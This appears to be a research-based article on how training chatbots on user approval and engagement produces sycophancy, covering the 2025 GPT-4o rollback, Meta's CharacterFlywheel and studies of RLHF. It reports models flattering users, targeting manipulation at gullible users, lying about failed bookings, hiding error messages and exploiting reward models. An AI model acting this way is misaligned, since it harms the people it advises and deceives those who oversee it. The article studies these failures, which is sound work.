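During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores its models' answers with several reward signals, each with its own weight. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

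The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together may have weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

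OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals based on users' approval score them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher once users' approval makes up more than about 43% of the weight. Two changes that each shift 25% of the weight towards approval would both pass if tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

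Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported a simpler explanation in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, OpenAI's teams examined the update afterwards and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI itself blamed several changes in combination and suggested only that user feedback probably amplified the problem. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal could show how much that signal contributed, but neither account describes such a test.

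### Good numbers and a bad impression

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the candidate versions on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing them by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

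By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the OpenAI team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, defended the use of this measure, saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful.

Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each new model, in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

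OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It acknowledges that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack took place outside the formal tests.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good results from users against the impressions of a few colleagues. They chose to launch, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

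### Why counting return visits didn't help

A return rate reflects a longer period than a thumbs-up, so it can reveal some errors that ratings miss, such as a confidently worded recipe that turns out badly. But flattery can raise both measures, and then no weighting of the two will detect it, as with the repeating reminder in the toy example at the start.

Experiments suggest that flattery has this double effect. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes research that Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science*. They put thousands of personal questions to 11 AI models, which agreed with the user 49% more often than people did. More than 2,400 people then talked to sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots. They trusted the sycophantic ones more and were more likely to rely on them again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing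 to apologise, so the conversations may have harmed their relationships while improving the chatbot's metrics.

People might have tired of the praise in a longer test. This can't be ruled out, because neither OpenAI nor the Times gave the length of the A/B test or the size of HH's lead. It would fit OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Whether this would help depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Asking people later whether the advice was good, as in the hindsight experiments described below, could expose flattery, but counting how often they return might reward it again.

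Heavy or rising use is also weak evidence that people benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used it. These associations don't show that heavy use does harm, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots more.

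### What exposed the problem

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By the weekend, people had noticed that ChatGPT was giving excessive and inappropriate praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

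Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The public may have noticed a problem that didn't show up in the A/B test because people could compare conversations. Someone told that their business idea is brilliant may be pleased and has little reason to doubt it, unless they also see ChatGPT praise a deliberately terrible idea and learn that its praise means very little. However, the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may differ from the rest, so they couldn't show how common the problem was.

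Restoring an earlier version only partly solved the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which Altman had also described as sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its default model therefore remained sycophantic into the summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. We can't tell from individual cases how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot.

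OpenAI promised in its 2 May account to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results are good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have stopped its launch.

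The pressure to raise the metrics continued. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A goal like this gives teams a reason to choose the versions that bring people back, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI trains its models on return visits.

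### How sycophancy gets into a reward model

Two years earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that human feedback could encourage sycophancy. They tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a piece of text more when users said that they liked it or had written it. When the researchers responded to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer could reduce Llama 2's accuracy by 27%.

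To test whether people's choices reward such behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic uses to train reward models. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices. It used the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaced the difference in reward with a weighted sum of the features on which the answers differed. If two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and agreement has a weight of 0.24, people will choose that answer 56% of the time.

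This simple model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people chose. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. The preference for flattery in the data is therefore slight, but reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into consistent behaviour, as the summaries ending in "pls halp" showed.

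In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or convincingly agreed. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

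The 95% figure exaggerates the problem because it compares corrections that offered no explanation with sycophantic answers that were each the best of 4,096 according to a similar reward model. Crowdworkers tended to prefer corrections that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They couldn't check the facts online. They also didn't necessarily believe the misconceptions, and a user who does may be less pleased to be corrected.

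Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant repeated users' mistakes less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated them more often and became more likely to praise whatever the user liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

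The researchers also used the reward model to choose from 4,096 answers by a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. So in roughly half of these cases, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

### Whose approval counts

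Later work suggests that the preference for agreement varies with who is judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the evidence is unclear. For each of three datasets of human choices, the Meta researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

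| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Most of the overall gaps are small, and many of the choices behind them were reasonable because the user was right. But Chatbot Arena visitors strongly favoured agreement when a user made a false claim about morality or a relationship. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are probably more like these votes than like recruited annotators' judgments, since both come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups of judges.

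Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This is relevant to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Targeting the users who reward bad advice

A chatbot that knows something about its users can also learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, months before the GPT-4o update. They repeatedly trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated all the users, partly because testing on real people would be costly and could be unethical.

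The simulated users described a problem such as a temptation to use drugs, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, wanted to book a ticket, or asked political questions. When all users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told users it had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave lower ratings if they heard about it.

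Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic. Only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice.

A simplified case shows the incentive. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% approve only of candid advice. Giving everyone candid advice earns 98% approval, and encouraging everyone earns 2%. A model that can tell the groups apart and give each the response it approves of earns 100%. The model doesn't need users to be described as gullible, since the researchers got similar results with other differences in the background information.

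This behaviour is hard to detect from averages. If a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 36% chance that none involves the targeted 2%. The trained models also did about as well as the original on standard toxicity tests and on two of the sycophancy tests developed by Sharma and colleagues. The sycophancy tests OpenAI promised to add would therefore help against flattery aimed at everyone, as in April 2025, but could miss flattery aimed at a few users.

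The fixes that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to the training data, even until they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

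The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots. The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, and real people may give fewer clues about what they will reward. Similar training also produced harmful behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, take over their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values.

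Approval was much lower when users had already acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often because they had come to regret it. In one group of cases, people had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then felt that the words weren't their own. But approval stayed above average when people had come to believe something false, since ratings can only reflect harms that users have noticed.

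These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful answers. Severe cases were also rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

### Newer models

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users found the new model cold and asked for the old one back, so OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms, though software developers could still use it.

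OpenAI's official reason for retiring GPT-4o was that few people still wanted it, with only 0.1% of users choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That would be about 800,000 people if the figure covered all 800 million weekly users the company reported in 2025. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, another reason was that officials had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. The Journal also reported that OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users. Its success on that measure lasted well beyond the length of a short A/B test, so a longer test of return visits might not have exposed its sycophancy.

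OpenAI has said that GPT-5, which succeeded GPT-4o, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to a Digital Trends summary of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. After consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for conversations with people in distress.

Outside researchers have found improvements too. A study from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both studies concern conversations with vulnerable people, and a model could improve in those conversations while still praising business plans too readily.

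Guyot (2026) reports in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* that nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations concern life advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 similar conversations with Claude. An automatic grader found it in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

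Claude usually hears only one side of a relationship, and people challenged its advice on relationships more often than on other subjects. Across all subjects, the rate of sycophancy was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles rather than by whether a user would have liked them.

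The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and the rate also fell in other areas. Anthropic tested it on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. But much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. It also can't tell from the conversations what people did with the advice.

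## Meta's chat characters: a reward model, user signals and weekly engagement tests

Most of what we know about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI's explanations and interviews with its staff. Meta has published a fuller account of a chatbot trained in a similar way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed between August 2024 and March 2025.

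The team's stated goal was engagement itself. It trained each version with a reward model, then ran a seven-day A/B test to check whether people used the characters more. A week is short, but much longer than the single reply that the reward model scores. The team needed the reward model to score individual replies during training because nobody can calculate how changing one of the chat model's 70 billion parameters would affect a week of chatting.

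### How one version led to the next

Each version after the launch went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Meta samples conversations between users and the current version. At least 10% of the sample covers the start of a conversation, and no single character supplies more than 3%.
2. Annotators read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging reply. Some annotators also chat with the characters and judge the replies as they go.
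3. The team fits the main reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Smaller models learn to predict what real users will do after a reply, such as continuing the chat within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up.
4. The chat model learns to imitate high-scoring replies, then trains against the main reward model by reinforcement learning.
5. If the new version passes a set of quality and safety checks, an A/B test compares it with the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

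The team removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long or emoji-heavy replies. It also had to keep collecting choices, because the reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on choices up to November 2024 matched annotators' choices on about 62% of the next batch of logged conversations and 55% of the next batch of live chats, compared with 50% for guessing. A new model trained on that batch as well reached 74% and 67%.

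Training on recent conversations also increased engagement with the chat model. In an A/B test, Nie and colleagues compared two models trained from the same starting point. Engagement depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher with the model trained on conversations from the latest version than with the one trained on older conversations.

### Breadth, depth and the eight live tests

Breadth is the share of days in the week on which a user engaged with the characters, averaged across the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engaged at least once.

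Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose 50 people send 40 messages each in a week and another 50 send 10 each, so the depth is 25. If a new version drives away all the light users, depth rises to 40, although total messages fall from 2,500 to 2,000. Breadth would also fall, which is a good reason to report both.

The table shows the results of the eight live tests and each version's win rate. The win rate is how often the reward model ranked a version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same message. "User" refers to real users' conversations and "internal" to those of Meta's testers and contractors.

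| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate (user) | Win rate (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

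Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Their count is slightly generous, because version 8's breadth fell, though by less than the margin of error. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains in both measures.

Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone, about equal to the version's total gain. Version 10 could also send pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for its higher engagement.

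The reward model also overstated how much the replies improved. Before the launch, human judges preferred each new version to the last 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model rated it better 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. Averaged over six versions, the reward model's margin above 50% was about five times the human judges' margin. The humans and the reward model may have judged different conversations, but a gap like this would be expected when a policy trains against the same kind of model that later grades it.

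### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate on user traffic of any version, at 70.7%. But in the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by a statistically significant 2.9%. On internal traffic, the win rate was only 43.7%, so the reward model more often gave the previous version's replies the higher score.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chat model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. This is the same overoptimisation that OpenAI measured with its gold model. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning.

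A better reply should usually do better on both measurements, whereas a reply that exploits an error in one will do better only on that one. Suppose real improvements raise both win rates from 50% to 56%, and a new habit adds another 15 points on user traffic because only that measurement overrates it. The win rate on user traffic will then be 71%, and the 15-point difference between the two rates can't have come from better replies. The difference was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other deployed version.

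As with groups of reward models, agreement between the two measurements doesn't guarantee quality, because both can be wrong in the same way. The live test is a more independent check because it records what users do and doesn't rely on a reward model.

The team also decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The evidence for these numbers is weak. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded 65% on user traffic, yet they had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but they report 68.1% for version 14. With only one clear failure, a ceiling of 70% would fit the data just as well. The difference between the two win rates also separates version 12 from the others more clearly than any ceiling does. Still, a cautious target can allow large gains, since version 13 had the largest gain in depth with a win rate of 58.8%.

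It is less clear which habits version 12 had picked up. Nie and colleagues mention aggressive use of emojis, which they later reduced by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. But their figures show emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, down from 20.2% of version 10's.

A separate experiment showed that correcting the reward model may not be enough to remove such a habit. The team deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so adding emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model tends to copy the style of earlier messages, so the team now also cleans up the conversations used for training.

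### Why thumbs and continued chats made poor rewards

The models that predict users' reactions gave scores for continued chats and thumbs-up that largely matched the main reward model's ranking of versions and rose from version 7 to version 12. But Nie and colleagues found four biases, so they decided against using the models directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

When a character asks a clarifying question, users tend to leave the question unrated and give a thumbs rating to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these ratings favours long answers over useful questions.

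Users also give many of their thumbs ratings at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night. The model can learn to associate pleasantries and flattery with approval. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The share of positive ratings varies between types of chat, such as romantic role-play and picture requests. Suppose 90% of ratings in romantic chats are positive, compared with 60% for picture requests. A model could predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of chat, without learning anything about which replies are good.

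Finally, a rating may reflect how happy the user already was. A user who enjoyed the previous five replies may still give a dull sixth one a thumbs-up. The models put too much weight on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the reply being scored.

Nie and colleagues also cite version 12's failure as a reason for the decision, which suggests that user signals may have contributed to the failure.

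A similar problem affected the choice of training conversations. The team wanted difficult ones, so it first chose those whose replies had the lowest average reward. But the reward model gave lower scores in longer conversations, so this method picked four times too many role-play and romantic chats. The team instead chose conversations where the scores of several possible replies varied most, since a wide spread suggests some replies are much better than others.

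Meta still uses predictions of continued chats and thumbs-up to help choose the replies that the chat model is trained to imitate. It selects them by best-of-n sampling with a minimum score, which is safer than reinforcement learning but doesn't remove the biases in these signals. If friendly endings score slightly higher, each new version will be trained on slightly more of them, and the effect could build up.

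### What a week of engagement leaves out

The team caught the problem with version 12 in the live test because the test measured engagement, which was what they wanted. The test can't show whether people benefited from talking to the characters. Some of the changes probably did help them. For example, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, as scored by an automatic judge, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Nie and colleagues say the characters serve entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they don't report any measure of well-being or how long the gains from each version lasted. Pandora's listeners took a year or more to react fully to extra adverts, and people may chat more for a week simply because a character has changed.

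Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), another group at Meta, are more explicit about this limitation. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, they studied a different Meta assistant, which the company also judged by seven days of engagement. They write that "engagement is not user welfare" and warn that a system tuned to increase engagement may prolong conversations unnecessarily.

Their own proxy was a model that predicts whether a person will start a new session within six hours. They point out that people may come back because the assistant helped or because it didn't, much as Bing's users searched again when the results were bad. The proxy was also an unreliable guide to engagement over a week. In 113 comparisons from eight experiments, it predicted a significant change 72 times, and in 31 of those, engagement moved significantly in the opposite direction.

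All 31 errors came from comparisons between models of different capability. Li and colleagues had already combined the proxy with three other features, including which of the two models was more capable, and the combined score never predicted the wrong direction in these experiments. They recommend it only for deciding which versions to test, and leave launch decisions to experiments and human review.

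Harmful conversations can also be long. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who had experienced such spirals, in which a chatbot seems to reinforce a user's delusions. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may both write more and invite such messages. But a chatbot version that produced more of these messages could raise depth and pass Meta's test.

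The publicly known concerns about Meta's characters were about content, which engagement figures don't measure. A teenager absorbed in a romantic chat would have counted towards both breadth and depth. In 2025, an internal document revealed that Meta's guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. Meta then said its chatbots would no longer discuss sensitive topics with teenagers. That October, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with the characters. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access worldwide while it built a new version, though adults could still use the existing characters.

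Engagement is arguably a useful metric even when the aim is well-being. The developers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, choose its instructions mainly by whether people return the next day. *SAGE* (2026), which describes their method, argues that clinical questionnaires are hard to run at scale and that people have to keep using the chatbot before it can help them. Ash's heavier users also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. But people who are getting better may be more willing to continue, so this doesn't show that a version that brings more people back will also make them healthier.

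Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies across the industry rarely find out whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it, while their revenue and retention targets reward further use. They propose that every provider offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being, using delayed measures such as users' regret and progress towards their goals.

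Developers can also add such measures to a live test. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training a chatbot on a combination of longer-term outcomes that includes signs of therapeutic progress, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for retention alone. The researchers would have stopped their experiment if distress or complaints had risen, even with more people coming back.

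## Feedback after the outcome: the hindsight experiments

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice as soon as it arrives has to guess how the advice will turn out. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the person too optimistic. One possible solution combines the two remedies by having people judge the answers, as in RLHF, but only after they learn a delayed outcome, such as whether the television they bought has the features they needed.

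### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. The study used two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

The researchers used 250 questions to compare each model's work before and after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of them knew which version of the model they were judging.

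RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points on reading tasks and 14 on programming tasks.

| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of people's judgements on this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
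| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first case, people did worse than chance after RLHF. The reading model had become better at inventing statistics and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programs had become harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed.

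However, the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given any of the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it.

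Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic, because human judges can't read everything either.

The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw: about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short. The critics corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. The original results still show that a model trained this way can mislead careful readers, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so.

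### When the judge sees only part of what happened

A judge with plenty of time can still lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF rewards when people see only part of what an assistant did.

In the main example, an assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the installation, the person can't tell whether it failed or the assistant never tried.

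Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, no attempt is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, because nobody knows to fix it. Half of all attempts succeed. A trusting person who finds nothing in the log thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values an empty log at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6.

| Assistant's behaviour | True average value | Average value to the person judging |
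|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | (6 − 5) ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hides errors | (6 − 6) ÷ 2 = 0 | (6 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 2.7 |

RLHF would train this assistant to hide errors. Honesty would score higher only if the person thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A judge who is too suspicious causes a different problem, overjustification, in which the assistant wastes effort proving that it did the work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting on last week's results, leaving no time to plan next steps. They prove that if RLHF leads to a worse policy because of what the judge can't see, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof covers cases where the same events always look the same to the judge. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

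A training method can correct for the missing information if it is given what the judge saw and believed. In four small tests where ordinary RLHF failed, this correction found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. But developers rarely know what a judge believed, and even when they do, the judge's choices may not be enough to work out what the judge wants.

### Foresight and hindsight value

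A customer can read all of a shop assistant's advice and still not know whether the product will do what they need. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will end.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a study from Princeton University, distinguish two ways to value a conversation. In simplified form:

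foresight value = sum over possible states s of b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = sum over possible states s of w(s) × U(s)

A state s is one way the world might be, such as the television having 8K resolution. U(s) is how well things would turn out for the person in that state, given what they do after the conversation. The two values differ only in the probabilities. The first uses b(s), the probability the person assigns to s after talking to the assistant, while the second uses w(s), which comes from a simulator that predicts outcomes without reading the conversation.

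Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the one on sale isn't 8K. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and leaving is worth 0. If the assistant falsely claims that the television is 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Immediate feedback therefore favors the lie over an honest answer, which is worth 0 because the customer leaves. A simulator with access to the specifications gives the purchase a hindsight value of −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

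The simulator can reward honesty even if it is somewhat inaccurate. If it wrongly gives the television a 30% chance of being 8K, the purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and honesty still earns more reward than lying. At 60%, the purchase is worth 0.2, and lying earns more. Simulator errors can therefore reward bad advice, but the assistant can't create those errors by raising false hopes. It can still influence what the customer buys, but it gains only if the purchase turns out well.

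Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback becomes more accurate as the simulation extends further into the future. How far it needs to extend depends on how much later consequences matter. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, consequences after day 30 account for at most about 4% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice, but if each day counts for 99% as much as the day before, they can account for up to 73%.

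### A simulated customer

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues created a shop where the assistant can see the prices and eight features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. Some features are listed as "not specified". The customer needs one particular feature and sometimes also wants the lowest price.

Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, plays the customer. It talks to the assistants of two shops, decides what to buy, if anything, and chooses the shop with the better service. With immediate feedback, it chooses without knowing how the purchases turned out. With hindsight, the same model first simulates the result, so the customer learns whether the product meets the requirement. The researchers trained smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 such choices.

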